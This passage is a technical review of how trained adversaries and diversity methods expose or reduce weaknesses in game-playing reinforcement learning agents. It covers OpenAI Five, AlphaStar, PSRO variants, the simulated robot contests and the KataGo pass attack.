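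The total includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Most of these teams were probably losing or expected to lose, but some may have had technical problems. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%).

The losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three other teams won three in a row. That would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams, so at least one of the published counts must be wrong. The ten wins also appear in other reports, however. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, so this team had almost certainly found a strategy that worked repeatedly.

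The details of that strategy come from ONE Esports, a news site, and are less certain than OpenAI's totals. The team avoided group fights and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. It killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached its own base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that destroyed buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so the game ended soon after the team reached it.

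People beat the program in a similar way in 2018. Self-play may partly explain why the weakness survived. If both sides in training usually seek group fights, the agent gets little practice against a team that avoids them, and its past versions play the same way. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave another reason in remarks quoted by ONE Esports. He said that some behaviour, including which items to buy, followed fixed rules that training could not change, although he thought the program could have learned to deal with invisibility.

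These exploits took skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the program won roughly its first 458 games, and that the 115 people who beat it had a high average rating. Brockman told the site that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work on hand-programmed bots. His claim seems fair, but the event lasted only four days, and the players could not access the network or train an opponent against it.

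After the event, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, for two months using the final version of its software. Rerun beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, but that result does not show whether the ten-win team's strategy would have worked against Rerun.

### How good the exploiters have to be

OpenAI Five might have learned to handle such a strategy if its training had included exploiters that found it. AlphaStar's league had exploiters, but it could only train the main agents to correct weaknesses the exploiters found.

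AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and the main agents also improved against the hand-chosen strategies. But some exploiters may have run out of time, because each had at most 4 billion steps to get from the imitation network to a winning strategy, while the main agents never restarted.

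*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league with less computing power. When its developers gave exploiters the same number of training steps as in the original, a single training period took more than ten days, and the league had too few players. When they reduced the number of steps, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent, and the problem got worse over time. In a league like that, a main agent that beats every exploiter may still be easy to exploit. The developers added new types of exploiter, including one that continually gave the main agent opponents of comparable strength, and report that this made training more stable.

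DeepMind could train stronger exploiters because it used 32 specialised processors for each of the twelve agents and trained them for 44 days. Zhang and colleagues note that having three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed for training, and later researchers have looked for ways to reduce it. *TStarBot-X* was one such attempt, and *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to make competitive self-play more data-efficient.

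Starting from human play limited AlphaStar's exploiters, as did computing power. DeepMind had good reason to use human data, because in the smaller experiments an agent trained without it reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936, and one that made full use of human data reached 1,540. But exploiters also have difficulty discovering aircraft by trial and error. If a winning strategy requires a long series of actions that people never take, an exploiter that starts from human games is unlikely to find it.

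That matters less on Battle.net, where the opponents are people, than it would against an opponent trained specifically to beat AlphaStar. Such an opponent could learn to attack a main agent that no longer changes, training for as long as its makers were willing to pay. Vinyals and colleagues report no such attack on the final AlphaStar agents.

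## 2019 to 2026: which opponents belong in the population

AlphaStar's exploiters gave it varied training opponents, but training them took a lot of compute. Since 2019, researchers have sought variety in other ways, either by changing which opponents each new policy trains against or by rewarding it for differing from the stored policies. They hope that an agent trained against more kinds of play will have fewer weaknesses for a new opponent to find.

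More variety does not always help. A population of a thousand policies that mix rock and paper in different proportions is no safer than a population of just rock and paper, because any combination of those policies is still a mixture of rock and paper. Adding one policy that plays scissors would help more than adding all thousand mixtures.

### Rectified Nash response

Ordinary PSRO trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture over the population. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out that once the population contains an equilibrium of the full game, no reply can beat the mixture, so the population stops growing, even though it may still be bad at punishing weak opponents. In the disc game, for example, three agents near the centre can form an unexploitable mixture, but each wins only narrowly.

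Their alternative, rectified Nash response, works as follows:

1. Find an equilibrium mixture over the population.
2. For each agent that the mixture uses, train a new version against only the agents that it beats or ties with, weighted as in the mixture.
3. Add all the new versions to the population and return to step 1.

In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, A would train against B and itself but never against C, the one opponent that beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training rock against paper would only make rock more like scissors, which the population already has. If every agent worked on its weaknesses this way, they would all become more alike. Training rock against scissors instead produces a rock that wins by more.

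The method maximises a quantity that they call effective diversity. If p(i) is the probability of agent i in the equilibrium mixture, and φ(i, j) is its average score against agent j, then

effective diversity = Σ p(i) · p(j) · max(φ(i, j), 0), summed over all pairs.

This is the average score when both players draw from the mixture and losses count as zero. It equals 1/3 in rock-paper-scissors, where three of the nine pairings are wins, and it is zero when one agent beats all the others.

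This method did best in Balduzzi and colleagues' comparison on Colonel Blotto and a second cyclic game, in which players place servers on a map to attract customers. Every method had the same number of training runs, and the final populations played their equilibrium mixtures against each other. These contests between populations do not measure how much a best response would win against any of them.

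Rectified Nash response has done worse in later tests. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran it on Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. It won only 39% of its games against ordinary PSRO and lost to both of the other methods they tried. In a second game, a policy is a point on a plane with seven hills, and a safe mixture has to cover all of them. Both rectified Nash response and ordinary PSRO got stuck there before exploring every hill.

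Yao and colleagues also note that rectified Nash response can converge without finding an equilibrium. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that wins 0.3 points from each of the other three, so that the equilibrium is to play the fourth move every time. If the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against scissors and itself, and the best reply to an even mixture of those two is rock, which averages 0.5. Paper and scissors are likewise the best replies to their own training mixtures, so the population never changes and its equilibrium mixture keeps losing 0.3 a game to the fourth move. Ordinary PSRO would find that move immediately, because nothing else beats an even mixture of the other three.

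Balduzzi and colleagues had anticipated a different problem. If every agent has a unique weakness, the method will find an exploit for each one and fill the population with narrow specialists.

### Different results and different play

Later variants of PSRO directly reward a new policy for being different. Policies can differ in the moves they choose or in their results against the same opponents. According to Yao and colleagues, most measures proposed before theirs concern results. These results-based measures treat a policy as its row in the payoff table and favour new policies whose rows no mixture of the existing rows can reproduce.

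Yao and colleagues prove that widening the range of results in this way is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower exploitability. Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has three improved moves. Each improved move works like its ordinary version, except that it beats that version instead of tying with it.

The player with the extra moves has stored scissors, improved rock and improved paper. The opponent has stored rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The player can now add one of two candidates:

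| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors (already stored) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Improved scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Half rock, half improved rock | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

Improved scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors because the two differ only against scissors, which the opponent has not stored. Improved scissors therefore gets no credit under a measure based on results. The other candidate scores higher because no mixture of stored policies can reproduce its row of results.

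The measure selects the wrong candidate. With improved scissors, the player can use each improved move a third of the time and win at least a third of a point a game on average. That is the value of the full game, so exploitability is zero. With the other candidate, the player can still guarantee only a fifth of a point, so exploitability stays at 2/15, or about 0.13. That candidate adds nothing because improved rock does at least as well against every move. Its results are unusual partly because it always loses to paper, and Yao and colleagues warn that rewarding unusual results can train a policy to lose on purpose.

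They propose measuring the difference in play instead. Their method trains each new policy to maximise

score against the opponent's mixture + λ · (distance to the nearest mixture of the player's own stored policies).

The distance reflects how much the two policies' move probabilities differ, on average, in the situations that come up in training games. The weight λ sets how much this distance counts relative to winning, and λ = 0 gives ordinary PSRO. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would take too long, so the method samples some mixtures and uses the closest one.

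Once rock and paper are in the population, this measure gives no reward for any blend of the two, because the blend's distance to the nearest mixture of stored policies is zero. It still rewards improved scissors, because no stored policy plays it.

Yao and colleagues prove that, as long as the population contains no equilibrium, no mixture of stored policies can imitate the policy that maximises this sum. If the population can no longer grow in this way, it must therefore contain an equilibrium. Enlarging the set of available mixtures can't make the safest one worse, but it may not make it better. The half-and-half candidate above also counts as new by this measure, because no stored policy plays ordinary rock, yet adding it leaves exploitability unchanged. The proof also assumes that training finds the true maximum, which can't be guaranteed with a neural network.

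A moderate reward for difference lowered exploitability more than a very small or very large one. The table shows the exploitability of the final populations, averaged over the two seats.

| Weight on difference (λ) | Seven-hills game | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PSRO) | 0.409 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | not tested | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.664 |
| 50 | 0.082 | not tested |

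In the seven-hills game, each of these rewards cut exploitability by at least four fifths. In Leduc poker, the best setting cut it by about 40%, but λ = 5 did worse than using none of these rewards. Yao and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ in advance. Their lowest exploitability in Leduc is still far above the 0.06 that neural fictitious self-play reached in 2016, although training budgets and definitions of exploitability vary between papers.

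In eight-card Goofspiel, where they could not calculate exploitability during training, their method won 58% of its games against ordinary PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash response.

### The cost of each new opponent

In PSRO, measuring how much policies differ takes much less time than training them or playing the matches for the payoff table. When Yao and colleagues timed their method on Leduc poker, training new policies took 59.9% of the time, playing the matches took 31.3%, the diversity measure took 7.9%, and solving for the equilibrium took 0.9%.

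Every new policy needs its own training run. The payoff table also grows with the square of the population, so going from 20 to 21 policies on each side adds 41 pairings. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a few well-trained opponents and many poorly trained ones. Poor training undermines PSRO, which assumes that training will find a winning reply if there is one.

The most direct remedy is to train several policies in parallel. Pipeline PSRO (2020) does this in a hierarchy, with each policy training against those below it. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek point out in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) that this saves time but not computing power, because the number of training runs stays the same. In Yao and colleagues' Goofspiel test, Pipeline PSRO won 53% of its games against ordinary PSRO, which is within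 the margin of error of an even result.

NeuPL (2022) stores the whole population in one neural network, with an extra input that selects which policy to play. The policies share what the network learns, so a new policy does not have to relearn the basics of the game. Bighashdel and colleagues write that the benefit depends on how well knowledge carries over between opponents, and that the method still creates new policies one at a time. Policies that share a network may also all misjudge the same kind of position, in which case none of them will exploit the others' mistakes.

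Fusion-PSRO (2024) keeps the policies separate but starts each new one from a merger of old ones, which is a better starting point than a random network. This should shorten training, but a policy that starts close to the existing population may also be more likely to end up similar to one already in it.

Bighashdel and colleagues propose Joint Experience Best Response, which instead reduces the number of games needed for training. In ordinary PSRO, each player's new policy trains in its own set of games, so a six-player game needs six sets per iteration. With Joint Experience Best Response, all players follow their current mixtures in a single set of games, and all the new policies train on the records from that set.

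The difficulty is that the records contain only moves that the current policies make. If none of them ever bluffs, the records cannot show whether bluffing would work, and the best response may depend on exactly such a move. Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies:

- The conservative version lets a new policy depart from the current mixture only in situations where the records contain enough data. This stops it from getting worse, but also from trying anything unfamiliar.
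- The exploratory version makes the players deviate from their usual moves while the records are being collected, so that the data cover more of the game.
- The hybrid version uses shared records in most iterations and ordinary separate training in the others.

In Leduc poker, ordinary PSRO was accurate but needed the most training games. The exploratory version, with deviations aimed at chosen moves, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of training games. The hybrid version came close to PSRO's accuracy with far fewer games. The conservative version seems least suited to finding unseen strategies, because it avoids the parts of the game where they would be.

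### Choosing opponents by tournament

Researchers in evolutionary computing have addressed the same question with quality diversity, a family of methods that search for good solutions of many kinds instead of a single best one. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviour into a grid and keeps the best solution found for each cell. A new solution competes only with the one in its own cell, so an unusual but weak solution can survive long enough to lead to something better.

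*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) used a method of this kind to evolve small neural networks for both sides of three simple games: Pong, a chase between a fast cat and an agile mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. In each generation, one side evolved against 50 fixed opponents from the other side. The researchers compared several ways of choosing those 50 from about 1,000 candidates.

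One method used an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the candidates' matches, and chose candidates whose matches looked different. Another had every candidate play the 50 previous opponents and ranked those opponents from easiest to hardest for each candidate. It then grouped candidates with similar rankings and took the best from each group. A third method chose candidates at random. The table shows the median win rate, over 20 runs, of each method's best policy in a final tournament among all the methods.

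| Side | Chosen by tournament ordering | Chosen by appearance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 59.8% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Pong, right | 64.1% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Cat | 56.7% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Mouse | 87.4% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Pursuers | 48.0% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Evaders | 91.9% | 90.6% | 89.1% |

Choosing opponents by appearance was no better overall than choosing them at random. A third of the method's games were tournament games, and Anne and colleagues gave the other methods extra training games to compensate.

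This need not contradict Yao and colleagues, who found fault with measures based on results, because the two papers tested different things. In the counterexample, results are misleading because no opponent plays scissors, and a tournament against 50 varied opponents is less likely to have such a gap. Yao and colleagues also compare the policies' move probabilities, whereas the look of a single match depends on both players and may differ in ways that don't affect who wins. Either kind of variety is useful only if the new policy lets some mixture do better in the worst case.

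Anne and colleagues also measured variety by counting the different kinds of challenge in each population. Populations with higher counts were not better at countering opponents. In the game with two pursuers, a typical randomly chosen population of pursuers was slightly more varied than one chosen by tournament, but none of its members could beat the most difficult evaders. The population chosen by tournament had a member that could beat each opponent, though not always the same one.

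Every policy in the final tournaments lost to at least one opponent, even when its population as a whole was strong. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 was a win for the cat. In a typical population chosen by tournament, for any given mouse, some cat scored at least 0.81, but even the safest single cat scored only 0.40 against its worst opponent. A player could therefore reliably choose a winning cat only by knowing in advance which mouse it would face.

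### Evolved programs against human ones

The gap between a population and its members was much wider in an experiment with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that run in the same computer memory and try to crash each other, and the last one running wins.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify Core War programs, called warriors, and MAP-Elites to choose which ones to keep. It first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. Most evolved warriors had learned to defeat their training opponent without becoming good at Core War in general.

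The main method, Digital Red Queen, evolves a new warrior in each round to defeat all its predecessors. The new warrior fights all the earlier ones at once in the same memory, so the method uses no payoff table or equilibrium mixture. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 starting programs and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written programs that the warriors had not faced in training.

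The average share of these programs that a warrior could beat or tie with rose over the rounds, even when each warrior trained against only its immediate predecessor. Training against the latest version therefore did produce general improvement here. Keeping more predecessors mainly reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles. There were 77% fewer with the full history of ten rounds than with only the latest warrior.

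Warriors from separate runs also became slightly more alike in their results against the human programs, though their code remained as different as before. Variety within each round's search still helped. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, which kept only the best warrior, evolution produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

One warrior that the researchers chose as an example beat 80.1% of the 317 human programs and tied with another 4.4%. That is a large improvement on 27.9%, but the warrior still lost to 49 programs, none of which was written to beat it. A program evolved specifically against it would be a harder test. The first experiment ran this kind of search against the human programs, and the resulting warriors together beat 89.1% of them. Kumar and colleagues do not report a similar search against their most general warriors.

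## 2019 to 2022: trained adversaries against simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots. They froze an agent, the victim, and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversaries reliably beat most of the victims after less than 3% as much training as the victims had, and several did so while lying on the ground.

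### The robots and their training

The victims came from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who trained them at OpenAI and published the networks. The robots compete in a physics simulator, where each controls its own joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner and a blocker start face to face. The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins.
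- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues at first rewarded the robots at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. They phased these rewards out over roughly the first 10–15% of training, and after that the reward depended only on the result of the game.

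The victims trained against randomly chosen older versions of their opponent as well as recent ones. Bansal and colleagues chose this method because one robot otherwise tended to get ahead early and the other never recovered. In a comparison on humanoid sumo, agents trained against the latest version won 25% of their games against agents trained in three other ways, while agents that met versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. The victims therefore had some protection against forgetting how to beat old strategies.

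### The attack

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps (moments at which a robot chooses a movement). Each adversary trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It could play the victim any number of times but had no access to the victim's network, and it received a reward only for winning. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and kept the best.

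In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the blocker that had trained with the victim. In Kick and Defend, according to slides by Gleave and colleagues, an adversary in goal won 93%, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper. The adversary never stood up in either game. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

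In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a separate re-implementation of the attack, with similar results. The attacker won 71% of matches in You Shall Not Pass, also by falling down and moving seemingly at random, but its success varied between games.

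The victims' training rules may help explain why they were unprepared. Bansal and colleagues gave a successful blocker its full reward only if it was standing at the end, and they gave goalkeepers a bonus for standing. The victims' training partners therefore had a reason to stay on their feet, while the adversaries in these two games did not. In sumo, Bansal and colleagues counted it as a tie when a robot fell before anyone touched it, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for that robot. Even so, the training rules fully penalized the victims for failing to win. A runner that failed to cross the line got the same penalty whether or not the blocker was standing, and a sumo wrestler lost as much for a tie as for a defeat.

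### Why the victims fell over

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims by having them play a robot that moved at random and a limp robot that did not move. These opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won as many as 30–50% in Kick and Defend, presumably because a kicker can miss an empty goal, but still far fewer than the adversary. The adversary must therefore do something more specific than behave oddly.

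The researchers next hid the opponent from the victim. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game, and did not otherwise change the victim's policy. The table shows how often the runner won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 22% | 99% |

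Blinding the runner to its opponent's body positions made it much worse against a normal blocker, but the adversary could then almost never beat it. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, blinding the runner would not have helped. The adversary won because the runner's network took the adversary's body positions as input and responded with bad movements.

These results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the adversary. This surprised Gleave and colleagues, who expected the simulated games to be transitive like the real sports, in which professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

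As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing strategies at random improves the worst result. A runner that played blinded in a random third of games would win just over 42% of the time against either blocker, whereas the normal runner's worst result is 14% and the blinded runner's is 22%. This calculation covers only the two blockers in the table, and a new adversary trained against the mixture might beat it more often than either of them would.

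Gleave and colleagues also recorded activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, in the victims' networks during games against a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to estimate how probable the activations in other games were. Activations in games against the adversary were the least probable, which fits the idea that the adversary puts the network into unfamiliar states.

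But the randomly moving robot produced activations that were only slightly more probable than the adversary's, and it almost never won at sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Unfamiliar activations alone therefore don't make a victim fail. They would also be an unreliable way to detect an adversary, because in Sumo Humans normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as unfamiliar as the random robot's.

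Finally, the researchers suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions supply 24 of the numbers its opponent observes, while an ant's supply 15. As expected, the adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. But this may instead be because a four-legged victim is harder to topple. Bansal and colleagues had noted that a humanoid moving at random falls within a few steps, while an ant moving at random is still a good opponent in a small arena.

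### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass for another 20 million timesteps. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker.

Gleave and colleagues then trained another copy of the runner against the adversary in half its games and the normal blocker in the other half. This copy resisted the adversary about as well as the previous one and lost less of its skill against the normal blocker, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. They suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate.

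When the researchers froze both versions of the retrained runner and trained new adversaries against them, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had. According to the slides, one new adversary won 88% of its games against a retrained runner and 76% against the original runner, which it had never trained against.

The new adversaries lay down in the runner's path and tripped it, whereas the first adversary had never needed to touch it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this change as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust. The runner had apparently become harder to confuse from a distance, but it lost just as often, and the new adversaries needed no more training than the first. A defender could repeat the process, but the experiment doesn't show how many rounds it would take.

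Self-play may fail partly because of where its search for opponents begins. During self-play, an opponent improves by small steps from its current policy. Training can settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a very different policy would win. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even there, because each adversary starts from a random network. They proposed training the victim against a growing pool of opponents to cover more of the possible policies.

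### A population as a defence

Bansal and colleagues had already tried training with a small population. They trained three policies as one another's opponents, then played the best of them against the best of three separate self-play agents. The policy from the group did significantly better in humanoid sumo and about equally well in ant sumo. But they did not train an adversary against it, so the comparison did not show whether training in a population protects an agent from an opponent that appears only after training has ended.

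In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that differed only in their random starting networks. Training alternated between teaching the opponents to beat a fixed protagonist and teaching the protagonist to beat all the fixed opponents. To test the protagonist, they then froze it and trained new adversaries against it.

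Every protagonist and opponent trained for 25 million timesteps. Training a protagonist and its n opponents therefore took n + 1 times as many timesteps as training a self-play agent. The adversaries could train for up to 50 million timesteps, twice as long as their victim. For each setting, the researchers generally trained five victims and attacked each with three adversaries.

One of the two games was the laser-tag game from Lanctot and colleagues' experiment. Czempin and Gleave made it zero-sum by taking a point from a player whenever its opponent tagged it, so an adversary with an average score above zero was beating its victim. Adversaries took fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to start beating self-play agents, though some of these agents were much harder to beat than others.

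Czempin and Gleave trained protagonists against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the first successful attack, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. An adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps against a protagonist trained with 80 opponents as against a self-play agent.

This gain was modest for 81 times the training. The protagonist and its opponents trained for just over 2 billion timesteps in total, while the adversary needed fewer than 30 million, less than 1.5% of that. This share was about the same as in the original attack on the humanoid robots.

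Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. But against self-play agents, their average score fell after 20 million timesteps, so self-play looked safer by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave attributed the drop to instability in the adversaries' training. An attacker could stop early and keep its best version, so a later decline gives the victim little protection.

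The other game was Simple Push, in which an aggressor and a defender move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Each player tries to be closer to the target than its opponent, but only the defender knows which landmark it is. The original attack failed in this game. The researchers then added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 signals at a time. The signals affected neither the players' movements nor their scores, so the best policy was to ignore them.

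With the channel in place, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much as the self-play defender had. Attacks succeeded with 50 or more possible signals and failed with fewer than 25. This is better evidence that input size matters than the sumo comparison is, because the players' bodies and the rest of the game stayed the same.

An adversary playing the aggressor did much worse and needed around 20 million timesteps just to match the self-play aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suspect the hidden target explains the difference. An aggressor has to watch the defender to work out where to go, so the defender can mislead it, much as the fallen blocker misled a runner that could see it.

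They therefore protected the aggressor by training it against a population of opponents, and here the defence worked well. When an adversary trained for as long as the aggressor, it did no better than the aggressor's own training opponents. After training twice as long, it beat the aggressor, but not by much. Two opponents protected the aggressor as well as 16, so the defence needed only three times as much training as self-play.

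It is unclear how far this success would carry over to other games. Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, which may be why two opponents were enough. Czempin and Gleave also suggest that even slightly more varied training may overcome the weakness that the extra channel created. In laser tag, where players had more ways to vary their strategies, training against 80 opponents did not make the protagonist safe.

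Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often tolerable, since a defender may have more computing power than the attacker and can limit how many games outsiders play against the agent. They do not expect the method to stop an attacker with the resources of a state. They leave open whether the number of opponents needed grows with the size of the game or only with its number of broad strategies. If it grows with size, the method would require a very large amount of computation in complex games, where each opponent also takes longer to train. The training opponents in their experiments differed only by chance, and Czempin and Gleave suggest that a smaller population might give the same protection if its members were trained to differ.

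### Adversaries that share the victim's score

In a zero-sum game, an adversary lowers the victim's score by raising its own. That is impossible when the players share a score. In the earlier game, two players score a point if they both choose a or both choose b. If one of them also has a third move that takes a point from both players, an adversary trained to make its partner fail will choose that move every time. The victim learns nothing from this, because no reply would have helped.

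*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game of this kind and proposes that the adversary's policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might play. This restriction rules out the third move but still allows the adversary to play b against a victim that always plays a. The victim can then improve by choosing a and b equally often, which guarantees it an average of half a point with any partner that satisfies the restriction. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, because the adversary is already trained to find a best response to the victim.

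Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the restriction by adding an extra agent called a manipulator. The adversary trains mainly to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that work badly with the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

The attack worked in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary. The agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise and the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Going anticlockwise is sensible when both cooks do it.

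The attack can also miss weaknesses. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent that had scored 0.98 in training still scored 0.96 against it. Another version of the attack, which looked for partners that worked well with some other agent but badly with the victim, brought the score down to 0.16.

### How good the victims were

An important unanswered objection to the robot experiments is that the victims were not very good. Wang and colleagues describe the agents in this earlier work as subhuman and note that an adversary in these games can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. A humanoid robot that can barely keep its balance may fall for many reasons, and a person would have walked around the blocker on the ground.

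The spinning-top hypothesis strengthens the objection. If the best players seldom form cycles, weaknesses like these might disappear with enough training. Gleave and colleagues could reply that their victims were the state of the art for these games and had trained by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, but this would not show how a much stronger agent would fare. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their victim because they expected a program so far above human level to be unusually hard to exploit.

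## 2022 to 2023: weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

With enough search, KataGo is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries that beat it, although both adversaries lose to a beginner. The first got KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule was enough to stop this. The second captures ring-shaped groups of stones. It won most of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, and people have since learned the same method.

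### The Go needed to follow the attacks

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then removes the group from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

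A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the scoring in these experiments, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before scoring. The computer rules in these experiments remove stones only from areas that an algorithm can prove are secure. All remaining stones count, so a few stray ones can stop a large area from scoring as territory.

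### Training against a frozen KataGo

The victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, and it did not change during the attack. The adversary could play against it as often as needed and see its output for any position, but could not read its weights. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary started as a small network with random weights, which needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's network. It trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

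Wang and colleagues also changed the tree search. A program that learns by self-play assumes that its opponent chooses moves as it would itself, which is true in self-play but wrong here. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead draws a move from the probabilities that KataGo's own network gives. On the adversary's turns, it follows the usual rule and explores the move c with the highest value of

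V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions searched so far after move c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to c. N counts the positions searched from the current one, N(c) counts those searched after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with good estimated results, and the second favours moves that the search has explored little. The averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move, because the adversary's network never learned to evaluate them.

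Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers correctly. A search that uses the correct answer as KataGo's reply gives the move a near-zero chance of winning. If KataGo's network would ignore the trap 90% of the time, the modified search gives the move a 90% chance.

This model of KataGo is accurate only when KataGo plays from its network without searching. A more exact version runs KataGo's search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the researchers mostly used the simpler model. Its inaccuracy sometimes made the adversary lose. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits a move, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. Simulating ten of KataGo's visits was enough to find the right move in two of those five games, while the hardest case needed 100,000.

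A random network would lose every game to the full KataGo and have little to learn from. The adversary therefore started against early, weak versions that KataGo's developers had published, and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Training for the ring attack had 28 stages, from an early network without search to the strongest network with 131,072 visits a move. Timbers and colleagues had similarly raised the number of visits when they attacked AlphaZero, but only to 800.

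### The pass attack

The first adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the areas KataGo surrounds. A human opponent would consider those stones dead. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The scattered stones stop most of KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary wins with its corner.

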